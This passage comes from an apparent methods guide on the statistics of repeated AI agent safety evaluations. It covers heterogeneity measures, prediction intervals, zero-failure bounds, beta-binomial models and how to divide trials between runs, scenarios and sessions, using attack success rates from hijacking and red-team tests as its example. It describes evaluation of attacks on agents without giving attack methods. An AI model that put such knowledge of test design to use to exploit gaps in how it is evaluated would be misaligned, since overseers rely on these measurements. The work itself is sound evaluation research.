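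A mixed model with terms for both scenarios and sessions automatically separates variation between scenarios from variation between sessions. If each laboratory drew its own 100 scenarios instead, the errors would be independent and 7.62 would be the right variance for each session. The five sessions would then estimate the average for new scenarios much more precisely, but it would be harder to tell how much the laboratories differ, because each one's rate would also depend on the scenarios it drew.

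## Measuring disagreement between sessions

The five invented sessions had attack success rates (ASRs) of 12%, 14%, 15%, 16% and 18%, and a Cochran's Q of 35.1 leaves little doubt that their true rates differ. According to slides from a Cochrane workshop on heterogeneity, testing for a difference isn't useful if some difference is inevitable. An evaluator mainly needs to know how large the differences are and what ASR the next session might have.

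### I², τ and the prediction interval

I² is the share of the observed variation between sessions that sampling error does not explain. With k sessions,

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q = (35.1 − 4)/35.1 = 88.6%,

and a negative result counts as zero. Higgins and Thompson (2002), in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis*, proposed I² because the older measures were hard to compare from one meta-analysis to another. The Q test depends on the number of studies, and the between-study variance τ² depends on the units of the result. I² has no units.

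τ, the standard deviation of the true rates, is 2.1 percentage points here.

The 95% prediction interval is the range expected to contain the true rate of a new session:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²) = 15 ± 2.78 × √(4.43 + 1.00), or 8.5% to 21.5%.

Here τ² accounts for how far the new session may fall from the average, and SE² accounts for uncertainty in the average. The multiplier 2.78 comes from a t-distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. Some statisticians use k − 2 instead, which gives a multiplier of 3.18 and an interval from 7.6% to 22.4%. The intervals below use k − 1.

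| Measure | Question | Five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| I² | How much of the observed variation is more than sampling error? | 88.6% |
| τ | How far do true session rates typically lie from the average? | 2.1 points |
| Confidence interval | Where is the average over such sessions? | 12.2–17.8% |
| Prediction interval | Where will the true rate of a new session be? | 8.5–21.5% |

Suppose a regulator wants the ASR to stay below 20%. The whole confidence interval is below that limit, but the prediction interval crosses it, and a new session has about a 5% chance of having a true rate above 20%. The prediction interval would still be wider than the confidence interval with more sessions. With a hundred sessions and the same spread, the confidence interval would narrow to about 14.6–15.4%, but the prediction interval would narrow only to about 10.8–19.2%.

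The prediction interval covers the new session's true rate on the same 100 scenarios. The observed rate also contains sampling error, so a single run at another laboratory could easily give anything from 6% to 24%. A result of 22% would not contradict the first five sessions.

With so few sessions, the interval is only a rough guide. It assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, and five numbers are too few to check that. Brini and Leung recommend prediction intervals for meta-analyses of about ten studies or more, and suggest calculating them by bootstrap when there are fewer. A bootstrap can handle the uncertainty in τ better, but it can't make up for having so few sessions.

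### Why I² is not a size

I² doesn't measure how much results differ, though many readers take it that way. *Basics of meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a treatment whose average effect is 50 points. A doctor can't tell from an I² of 50% whether the effect ranges from 40 to 60 across populations or from 10 to 90.

In repeated evaluations, I² depends heavily on the number of runs per session. If sampling error has the same variance v in every session, the underlying share is τ²/(τ² + v). With τ² fixed at 4.43, this gives:

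| Runs per session | Sampling variance | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.1 points | 44% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 points | 89% |
| 100 | 0.057 | 2.1 points | 99% |

The sessions disagree by the same amount in all three rows. I² is higher when an evaluator does more runs, because less of the variation is sampling error. Someone who read I² as the amount of disagreement would wrongly conclude that the evaluation with more runs was less reproducible.

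I² also depends on how the evaluator calculates the error bars. The 88.6% figure is based on the variance between runs of the same scenarios. The same five rates give 74.5% with the binomial variance for 1,000 independent trials, and 0% with the clustered variance for new scenarios. Switching from the between-run variance to the binomial variance lowers τ only slightly, from 2.1 to 1.9 points.

Higgins, Thompson and colleagues made I² widely known in medicine with *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses*, where they tentatively suggested calling values of 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high. These labels are still common, but they work badly for large evaluations. Suppose five sessions of 100 runs each gave 14.4%, 14.8%, 15.0%, 15.2% and 15.6%. I² would be 71%, close to "high", even though τ would be only 0.4 percentage points. Migliavaca, Stein and colleagues (2022) found that meta-analyses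 of prevalence often have a high I² even when the studies don't differ greatly. Their advice to describe the expected range with a prediction interval also applies to ASR, which is a single proportion like prevalence.

I² is also imprecise when there are few sessions. In the five-session example, its 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* recommends particular caution when this interval is wide. von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, shows that I² is also biased when there are few studies. Small meta-analyses are common, and the median Cochrane meta-analysis has seven or fewer studies.

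Whether I² is too high or too low on average depends on the true share. If five equally precise sessions have identical true rates, I² still averages 14%, because negative values are set to zero. If the true share is 44%, as with one run per session, I² averages only 32% and is exactly zero about three times in ten, so an I² of zero is as weak a sign of agreement as a small Q.

### An absolute alternative

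Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the studies. It applies to log odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event under two treatments. They treat each yes-or-no outcome as the visible result of a hidden continuous quantity that either crosses a threshold or doesn't. For example, a patient counts as a responder if symptoms fall by at least half. If the hidden quantity follows a logistic distribution, its variance on the log-odds scale is π²/3, or about 3.29, and the measure is

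τ²/(τ² + π²/3).

This is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from differences between studies. I² instead compares τ² with the sampling error of a study's average, which shrinks as the study grows, while π²/3 stays the same whatever the study's size. For five trials of the antidepressant fluoxetine, Yang and colleagues calculated this share as 2.6% from the number of responders and 4.0% from symptom scores.

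The same formula applies to the log-odds of failure in the invented sessions. At a failure rate of 15%, a τ of 2.1 points is about 0.165 in log-odds, so the measure is 0.027/(0.027 + 3.29), or 0.8%, while I² is 89%. Both are correct, because the differences between sessions are large compared with the error of a ten-run average but tiny compared with the randomness of a single trial.

Yang and colleagues call values up to 20% low heterogeneity, which could be misleading in safety work. Suppose an agent's failure rate is typically 1%, but the rate in a given session is often double or half that. Then τ is about 0.7 in log-odds and the measure is 13%, which still counts as low, although a regulator would care a lot whether the rate was 0.5% or 2%. For a single ASR, τ in percentage points and the prediction interval are easier to interpret.

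### Runs or scenarios as studies

I² can be calculated for any set of results treated as studies. Suppose a developer treats the ten runs of the first invented session as ten studies and uses the binomial variance for each. Runs of the same scenarios vary less than the binomial formula predicts, so Q averages 4 instead of 9, and I² is zero about 98% of the time. Even with the correct variance, I² is zero more than half the time.

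The scenarios differ greatly, but every run contains the same mix of them. An agent that always fails the same 15 scenarios would also have an I² of zero across runs, so that value gives no information about differences between scenarios. At most, it suggests that nothing shifted whole runs up or down.

If the developer instead treats each scenario as a study with k trials, the share can be calculated from the intraclass correlation (ICC):

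I² = k × ICC/(1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

With ten trials and an ICC of 0.553, I² is 93%. The same 1,000 trials can therefore give an I² of 0% or 93%, depending on whether we treat the columns or the rows of the grid as the studies.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, used tasks as studies. They tested whether ten examples in the prompt help GPT-5.2, a language model without tools, to solve scientific calculations. Each field had 12 tasks, with 50 trials per task with the examples and 50 without. A random-effects model then combined the changes in accuracy:

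| Field | Average change | I² | Standard deviation of the 12 changes | Tasks better / worse / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −12.8 points | 91% | 20 points | 0 / 9 / 3 |
| Chemistry | −5.3 points | 95% | 33 points | 3 / 5 / 4 |
| Geoscience | +13.1 points | 95% | 27 points | 6 / 4 / 2 |

The I² values are nearly equal, but the effects varied in direction in chemistry and not in economics. In economics, the examples never raised accuracy, and the tasks differed only in how much it fell. In chemistry, accuracy rose by 66 points on one task and fell by 56 on each of two others. The I² values are high partly because of the 50 trials. With five trials, the same differences between tasks would give an I² of about 50% in economics and 65% in the other two fields.

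The averages depend on a few tasks. When Jang and colleagues left out the two most extreme tasks in each field, the plain average gain in geoscience fell from 13.3 to 4.6 points, and the loss in economics fell from 15.7 to 9.2. Neither changed direction, so the contrast between the fields is probably real, but its size depends a lot on which tasks the researchers chose.

### How much of the variation is repetition

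In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the configuration of an agent that had to find and operate specialist models for four tasks in astronomy and genomics. They changed the information in the prompt, the handling of the model's reasoning, the instructions to verify answers, the time limit and the model's size. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each task.

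About 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, and the other 46% was between configurations. These percentages come from the main experiment, which accounts for 8,640 of the 18,240 released runs, and only from the three tasks where the specialist model is better than the agent's own language model. They exclude runs that did no better than a trivial answer. Including every run that finished raises the share due to repetition to 61%.

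The 54% applies to single runs. Averaging five runs reduces the noise, so if each configuration were a study with five completed runs, an ICC of 0.461 would correspond to an I² of 81%. Most of the variance between single scores is noise, but most of the variance between five-run averages would come from real differences between configurations.

Both figures depend on the configurations compared, so neither is a general property of agents. Information, which ranged from no help to a complete recipe for the task, had the largest effect. With the recipe, every finished run of one astronomy task reached the specialist model's score. If the configurations had differed less, the share due to repetition would probably have been higher. The study also provides little evidence about sessions, because evaluators try to keep the configuration the same from one session to the next.

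### Agreement or contradiction among 126 agents

In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) treated 126 agent configurations as studies, each pairing a language model with a framework, or scaffold. They used 64,380 attempts at SWE-bench Verified to measure, for each configuration, how strongly a feature of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of turns, is associated with solving the task.

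This association, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a lower value of the feature goes with success. Seven configurations solved too many or too few tasks to give a usable r. For the remaining 119, three of the features gave:

| Feature | Average r | I² | Positive r | Negative r | Rough range of true r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.32 | 91% | 111 | 4 | 0 to 0.65 |
| Share of actions spent exploring | 0.02 | 89% | 61 | 44 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
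| Error rate | 0.01 | 69% | 47 | 48 | −0.15 to 0.15 |

The associations of turn count and exploration share with success have almost the same I². Nearly all configurations do better on shorter attempts, but more exploration goes with success in some configurations and with failure in others. Ma and colleagues therefore publish the number of positive and negative results beside every I², and note that an I² of 80% is compatible with either pattern.

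The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures. With about 510 attempts per configuration, around half of them successful, r has a sampling error of about 0.05. Multiplying this by √(I²/(1 − I²)) gives τ, which is about 0.17 for the number of turns and 0.08 for the error rate.

The range shows how strong the associations are, which the counts leave out. Exploration is a more serious contradiction than the error rate, because more of its associations are strong in one direction or the other. Ma and colleagues call the error rate the cleanest case of opposite meanings because its configurations split more evenly, 47 to 48. But its true associations are mostly weak, and sampling error must have given some of them the wrong sign.

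The same check is useful when several sessions each compare an agent with and without a defence. Reports should give the number of sessions in which the defence helped, together with the size of each difference and its standard error, because a defence with no effect would also seem to help in about half the sessions.

### Attributing differences to a cause

Meta-regression tests whether a known feature of the sessions explains why their results differ. Suppose the invented sessions at 16% and 18% used a new grader and the other three an old one. The model adds a term to the random-effects equation,

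y_j = μ + βx_j + u_j + e_j,

where x_j is 1 for the new grader and 0 for the old one, so β is the average difference between sessions with different graders. The term u_j now covers only the differences that the grader doesn't explain.

The old-grader sessions average 13.7% and the new-grader sessions 17%, so the estimate of β is 3.3 points. The remaining τ² is 1.65, down from 4.43. The share explained is

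R² = 1 − 1.65/4.43 = 63%.

This is weak evidence against the new grader, because the 95% interval for β runs from −1.0 to 7.7 points, which includes zero. Of the ten ways to pick two sessions out of five, two (the two lowest or the two highest) give an R² of 63%, so a label unrelated to the results would explain this much of the variance one time in five.

Ma and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. They used meta-regression to test whether the framework or the language model family explained the differences between configurations. The framework explained 64% of the differences in the number of turns, and the model family explained 10%. But with 43 frameworks and only 119 usable configurations, a regression can fit noise. When they shuffled the framework labels at random, the framework still explained 33% on average, and more than 45% in 5% of shuffles.

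Seven of the 13 features they tested this way passed the shuffling test. The test matters for features such as the share of actions spent on testing code, where the framework explained 34% of the differences and the model family explained 32%, but only the model family did better than shuffled labels. This is because there are only six model families, which leaves less room to fit noise.

Brini and Leung cite a rule of thumb of at least ten studies for each feature in a meta-regression. By this rule, an evaluator would need about 30 sessions to examine the machine, the date and the grader in one regression. Even with 30 sessions, a regression could not separate the effects of features that changed at the same time, for example if a laboratory installed a new grader and moved to new servers in the same week.

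An experiment is usually better than meta-regression. To test the effect of changing the grader, the evaluator can apply the old and new versions to the same stored transcripts, as Liu did. To test the effect of changing the machine, the evaluator can run the agent on both machines on the same day. Wiedmann and colleagues could separate five factors because they ran every combination, whereas Ma and colleagues were limited to the combinations developers had submitted to a leaderboard. Meta-regression is most useful for identifying possible causes in old data, which an experiment can then test.

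### When not to give an average

Brini and Leung argue that the decision to combine studies should depend on whether the average answers a meaningful question. Some researchers refuse to combine studies when I² is high, which Brini and Leung call a misunderstanding because random-effects models exist to combine results that differ. Their position is clearly right for repeated evaluations, since an evaluator can push I² above any cut-off just by adding runs.

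The average is misleading when no session is near it. Suppose three sessions on one endpoint gave 4%, 5% and 6%, and two on another gave 29% and 31%. The average is again 15%, but no user would meet an agent with that rate. The formula for the prediction interval gives −27% to 57%, and since a rate can't be negative, a bell curve doesn't fit. The evaluator should report about 5% for one endpoint and 30% for the other. An overall rate would make sense only for a known mix of users, with each endpoint weighted by how many people use it, not by how many sessions the evaluator ran.

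An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If a defence lowers the ASR by 10 points in half the sessions and raises it by 10 in the other half, and each change is well beyond its sampling error, the average change of zero would wrongly suggest that the defence does nothing. Similarly, the average loss of about 5 points in the chemistry result is little use to someone whose task might gain 66 points or lose 56.

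Sessions whose graders count different things as a hijacking should also stay apart, even if their rates agree and I² is low.

If the sessions disagree widely and nobody can find the reason, the most informative results are the individual rates, τ and the prediction interval. An average is still a defensible description of those sessions, but it shouldn't be the main result if the prediction interval contains both rates that would lead to approval and rates that would lead to rejection.

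## Rare failures and runs with no failures

In the five invented sessions, the agent failed at least 12% of the time. Developers of recent models often report much rarer failures, or none at all, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Several of the usual formulas don't work when a result has no failures.

A session with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so an inverse-variance average would give it infinite weight and come out at 0%, whatever the failure rates in the other sessions. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because the log-odds of a zero failure rate are minus infinity. Deeks and colleagues advise against all inverse-variance methods for rare events, including DerSimonian–Laird, and warn that problems can appear at risks as high as 1 in 10.

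### Adding a half, or dropping the run

Most meta-analysis software handles a zero count by adding 0.5 to both the number of failures and the number of passes. A run with no failures in 100 scenarios then has a failure rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

Shafeen, Al Qahtani and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, show how much this can matter. They combined ten groups of children who had had a severe inflammatory illness after COVID-19. Six months or more later, 3 of the 432 children still had weak heart function, and seven of the ten groups had no cases. The pooled rate depends heavily on how one treats those seven:

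| Method | Pooled rate |
|---|---|
| Cases divided by children, 3/432 | 0.69% |
| Exact binomial model | 0.69% |
| Add 0.5 to each cell | 2.23% |
| Add 0.1 to each cell | 1.62% |
| Add 0.01 to each cell | 1.96% |
| Drop the seven groups, 3/181 | 1.66% |

Adding half a case to each of ten groups adds five cases to the three real ones, which raises the rate to 8/442, or 1.8%. The rest of the increase comes from the weights. The variance of the log-odds is roughly one divided by the number of cases, so a group of 21 children with no cases gets almost the same weight as a group of 68.

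A smaller correction isn't reliably better, because it also gives less weight to a group with no cases. A tiny correction therefore has nearly the same effect as dropping the group. As the correction approaches zero, the weighted average approaches 2.1%, the average for the three groups with cases alone.

Dropping runs without failures biases the estimated failure rate upward because it removes the lowest results. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of independent trials and each run has 100 trials. About 90% of runs will have no failures. The remaining runs each have a failure rate of at least 1%, and they average 1.05%, about ten times the true rate.

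Medical reviewers drop trials with no events in either group because those trials give no information about which treatment is riskier. This practice is disputed. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* shows, in deliberately extreme examples, that including these trials can make a significant effect disappear. The reason for dropping them doesn't apply to an attack success rate (ASR), which is a single rate, so a run with no failures is evidence that it is low.

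If each session tests two agents, the evaluator can compare their odds of failure with Peto's method, which needs no correction unless no session has any failures. Deeks and colleagues report that Peto's method was the least biased at rates below 1%, as long as the groups were of similar size and the effect was not very large. Evaluators can easily give both agents the same number of trials, but the method still treats those trials as independent.

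### Modelling the counts directly

Modeling the number of failures works better than calculating a rate and a variance for each session. The binomial probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so sessions with no failures pose no problem. A mixed logistic model can use this exact probability while letting p vary between sessions.

Shafeen and colleagues obtained their 0.69% this way, with a 95% interval from 0.22% to 2.13%. The model estimated almost no variation between groups, but they rightly don't treat this as evidence that the groups agree, since three cases are too few to reveal much about variation. They had originally planned to add 0.5, but changed the main analysis during peer review when they saw how much this correction affected the result. An evaluator who expects few failures can choose the exact model in advance.

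The exact model also has limits. When Shafeen and colleagues kept only the three groups that passed their strictest quality check, there were no cases among 125 children. The model then had no finite estimate, so they reported a plain binomial interval from 0% to 2.91%. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* found that mixed models need enough studies, and cited a suggested minimum of about ten events. In its simulations, which compared two groups, a continuity correction did better when there were few studies.

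The beta-binomial distribution can handle both zeros and clustering. Each scenario gets its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and the trials of that scenario are independent draws with that probability. The two parameters, a and b, determine the mean and the intraclass correlation (ICC):

mean = a/(a + b)

ICC = 1/(a + b + 1)

If a + b is large, all scenarios have nearly the same probability and the model reduces to the binomial. If a and b are both well below 1, most scenarios either almost never fail or almost always do. The probability that a scenario passes all of k runs is

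b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance of passing the next run after passing all the earlier ones.

The invented grid has a mean failure rate of 0.15 and an ICC of 0.553, which give a = 0.12 and b = 0.69. With these values, a scenario has an 85% chance of passing its first run, a 93% chance of passing its second if it passed the first, and a 99% chance of passing its tenth if it passed the previous nine. The model predicts that 66 of the 100 scenarios will pass all ten runs. The true expected number is 63, while a binomial model that gives every scenario the same 15% failure rate predicts only 20.

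### More variation than the binomial, and less

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), report that repeated evaluations often vary more than a binomial model predicts, especially for agents. This seems to contradict the ten-run coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which the totals varied less than the binomial formula predicts in all 12 configurations. But the same grid can show both patterns:

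| Count in the invented data | Binomial variance | Actual variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of one scenario in ten runs | 1.28 | 7.62 | 5.98 |
| Failures in one run of 100 scenarios | 12.75 | 5.70 | 0.45 |

The ratio for the scenario counts is the design effect, 1 + 9 × ICC, and the ratio for the run totals is 1 − ICC, because every run contains the same scenarios.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on 99 programming problems. For a typical model, the pooled binomial interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

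Buran and Čadek's model predicts each agent's chance of success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, then uses a beta-binomial for the repeated attempts. The beta-binomial fitted markedly better than a binomial on both AIME 2025 (a mathematics test) and Toolathlon (a test of agents that use tools). The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which affects comparisons between two agents.

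*HoF-Bench* (2026) fitted a model of the same form to ten language models that searched for known security flaws four times each:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = α + θ_i − δ_j,

where θ_i is the strength of scanner i and δ_j is the difficulty of flaw j. The number of detections is beta-binomial with a = κp_ij and b = κ(1 − p_ij), so repeated attempts have an ICC of 1/(κ + 1). It predicted results much better than the binomial version, which suggests that attempts by one model at one flaw resemble each other even after allowing for strength and difficulty.

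A likely reason, as in the HiBayES comparison, is that a task's difficulty varies from model to model. A shift shared by all attempts in one session could have the same effect, and κ can't distinguish the two.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose a developer patches the invented agent and repeats the ten runs, and the agent fails none of the 1,000 trials. If the trials were independent with failure rate p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when p is 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For n independent trials the exact bound is

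1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that didn't appear in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers must also consider how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For example, if the developer's grader misses half of all hijackings, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

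But the developer tested only 100 scenarios. With the design effect of 5.98 from the original grid, the 1,000 trials give as much information as 167 independent trials, and the bound becomes 3/167, or about 1.8%. If each scenario always behaves the same way, nine of its ten runs add no information, and the bound is 3/100, or 3%.

The 1.8% figure is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial bound instead, which gives 1.1% with the same ICC. This bound is lower because repeated runs do more to reveal an occasional failure than to make an average more precise.

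Both calculations need an ICC, which can't be estimated from results with no failures, so the developer has to take it from another evaluation. For rare failures, the ICC is roughly the probability that a scenario that failed once will fail again when rerun. In the public attack competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, which suggests an ICC of 0.5 or more. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, the only attack that succeeded worked 7.5% of the time, which gives an ICC of about 0.07.

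Other possible sources measure ability. Zhou and colleagues found ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found values between 0.41 and 0.61 for mathematics problems. The choice matters a lot:

| Borrowed ICC | Basis | Bound from design effect | Bound from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent trials | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.07 | Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.5% | 0.4% |
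| 0.553 | Original invented grid | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.74 | Zhou and colleagues, median | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 1 | Every scenario always behaves the same way | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The 3% bound holds for any ICC, because a scenario is at least as likely to fail at least once in ten runs as it is to fail in a single run. The bound assumes that the 100 scenarios are independent draws. If they came from ten templates and all versions of a template behaved alike, the bound would be 26%. If scenarios are independent, Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios gives a bound of 2.3% for new scenarios.

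For another run of the same 100 scenarios, the right bound on the average failure rate is 0.3%, whatever the ICC. A single scenario could fail much more often, since one that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all ten runs. None of these bounds covers a change of machine, endpoint or grader in a new session.

### Stating the prior

A Bayesian model also gives a finite answer when there are no failures, but the prior then matters more than usual. A beta prior acts like a failures and b passes that the evaluator adds to the data. For 1,000 independent trials without a failure, three priors give these results:

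| Prior | Average estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Old agent's 15%, counted as 20 trials (a = 3, b = 17) | 0.29% | 0.62% |

The first two priors are both common ways of expressing ignorance, yet one gives an average twice as large as the other. According to Cochrane training slides, even priors meant to carry little information may dominate a meta-analysis of rare events. The third prior makes sense only if the patched agent is still similar to the old one. An evaluator should state the prior and show how the bound changes under another reasonable choice.

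### How slowly new failures appear

Under a binomial model with a common failure rate of 15%, the share of scenarios that have never failed halves about every four runs. Bay and Yearick show that under a beta-binomial model it falls much more slowly. They study how often a model never solves a problem, but the mathematics is the same for an agent that never fails a scenario. After many runs, the probability of no failures in n runs is approximately

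Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × n^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law, so halving the share requires multiplying the number of runs by 2^(1/a). For the invented data, with a = 0.12, that is a factor of about 300. The predicted shares of scenarios without a failure are:

| Runs | Binomial | Beta-binomial | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
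| 10 | 20% | 66% | 63% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 38% | 60% |

The slow decline comes from scenarios with very small failure probabilities. A few clean runs rule out scenarios where the agent often fails, but they provide little evidence about those where it fails one time in a thousand.

The beta-binomial prediction is close to the truth after ten runs but far too low after a thousand. This is because a beta distribution gives every scenario some chance of failure, while 60 of the invented scenarios have none, a difference that ten runs couldn't have revealed.

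Real data can also depart from the model in the other direction. *PROBE* (2026) had coding agents search for bugs repeatedly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, five runs produced 5,689 distinct findings and ten runs produced 7,472. The binomial model estimated that only 7,577 findings were possible in total, which is hard to believe when new ones were still appearing so quickly. The beta-binomial fit set a to the lowest value allowed, 0.01, because the agents kept making more rare findings than the model could account for. Extrapolating from ten runs to thousands of uses therefore depends on an assumption about rare failures that ten runs can barely test.

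### What a clean result can prove

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published by Bandana Kaur in July 2026, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. The probability of no harm in n independent trials is lower under the higher rate by a factor of

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ, or about e^(−np/2).

Someone who wants the odds to shift towards the lower rate by a factor of F therefore needs about 2 ln(F)/p trials. The exact numbers are:

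| Requirement | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Chance of a clean result at rate p below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The required factor depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both rates seem equally likely beforehand, the factor should be 100. With at most 100,000 trials, seeing no failures can't shift the odds by even a factor of 2 if p is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

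Kaur's calculation depends heavily on the assumption that trials are independent. For p = 1%, the patched agent's 1,000 clean trials shift the odds by a factor of about 150 if the trials are independent, but by only 1.7 if repeated runs of a scenario always give the same result.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed harm. With 520 trials and p = 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much information. But here both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because the expected number of harms is about five at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean test can outweigh a known failure.

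A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones needs far fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks as they go, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 9. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the previous results. To estimate the 90% figure, evaluators must try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes such a figure.

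Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. If the true harm rate is 1%, seven of the eight have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. At 0.1%, none of them does, and AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would show no failures 59% of the time. The harm rates are assumptions, and the suites measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The comparison therefore shows what tests of these sizes could detect and doesn't measure how good each suite is.

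In nine documents that developers published about their models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so this figure is the share of prompts with a harmful response. The card doesn't give the share of all responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

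None of the nine documents, which date from 2023 to 2025, reports how strongly repeated responses agree. Some newer cards contain more detail. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the number of computer-use scenarios, attempts per scenario and scenarios the attacker broke, which is enough to calculate the ICC of 0.07 used above.

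## Choosing the numbers of runs, scenarios and sessions

An evaluator can split 1,000 trials into 100 scenarios run ten times each or 1,000 scenarios run once each, in one session or several. These designs need about the same computing time, but some estimate the failure rate more than twice as precisely as others.

### Three sources of error

Suppose S sessions each make R runs of the same n scenarios, and the question is what attack success rate (ASR) to expect with new scenarios in new sessions. The variance of the overall average is

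τ²/S + B/n + W/(nSR).

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between sessions, B is the variance of the failure probabilities between scenarios, and W is the average variance of a single trial within a scenario. Adding runs reduces only the last term. In the invented data, B is 705 and W is 570, both in squared percentage points.

Psychologists have long used such formulas to decide how many questions and raters a test needs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds a term for prompt wordings, which shrinks only when the design includes more wordings, and a term for graders, which shrinks only when it includes more graders. The three-term formula also leaves out changes that affect only some scenarios in a session, as in the second invented session. These would add a term that shrinks as n × S grows.

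### Dividing 1,000 trials

Leave out session differences at first. The last term is then 570/1,000 = 0.57 for any way of dividing 1,000 trials, so only the number of scenarios matters:

100 scenarios × 10 runs: √(7.05 + 0.57) = 2.76 points

200 scenarios × 5 runs: √(3.53 + 0.57) = 2.02 points

1,000 scenarios × 1 run: √(0.71 + 0.57) = 1.13 points

Now suppose that true rates vary between sessions with τ = 2.1 points, as in the five invented sessions. This variation adds 4.43 to the variance of every single-session design, so the standard error can't fall below 2.1 points however many runs or scenarios the session contains. A 95% interval would extend at least 4 points to each side of the estimate.

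| Sessions | Scenarios | Runs per session | Standard error, τ = 0 | Standard error, τ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 2.76 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 2.02 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.13 | 2.39 |
| 10 | the same 100 each time | 1 | 2.76 | 2.84 |
| 5 | the same 200 each time | 1 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 200 new ones each time | 1 | 1.13 | 1.47 |

Spreading 1,000 scenarios over five sessions lowers the standard error from 2.39 to 1.47 without extra trials. With only 100 scenarios, ten sessions help less because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of scenarios.

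For a fixed test suite the scenario term disappears, and extra sessions reduce the standard error much more. Ten runs of the same 100 scenarios in one session give a standard error of 2.2 points for the average over sessions, while one run in each of ten sessions gives 1.0 points. A developer who reruns a suite after each update should therefore run it once a night for ten nights rather than ten times in one night, unless starting a session is expensive.

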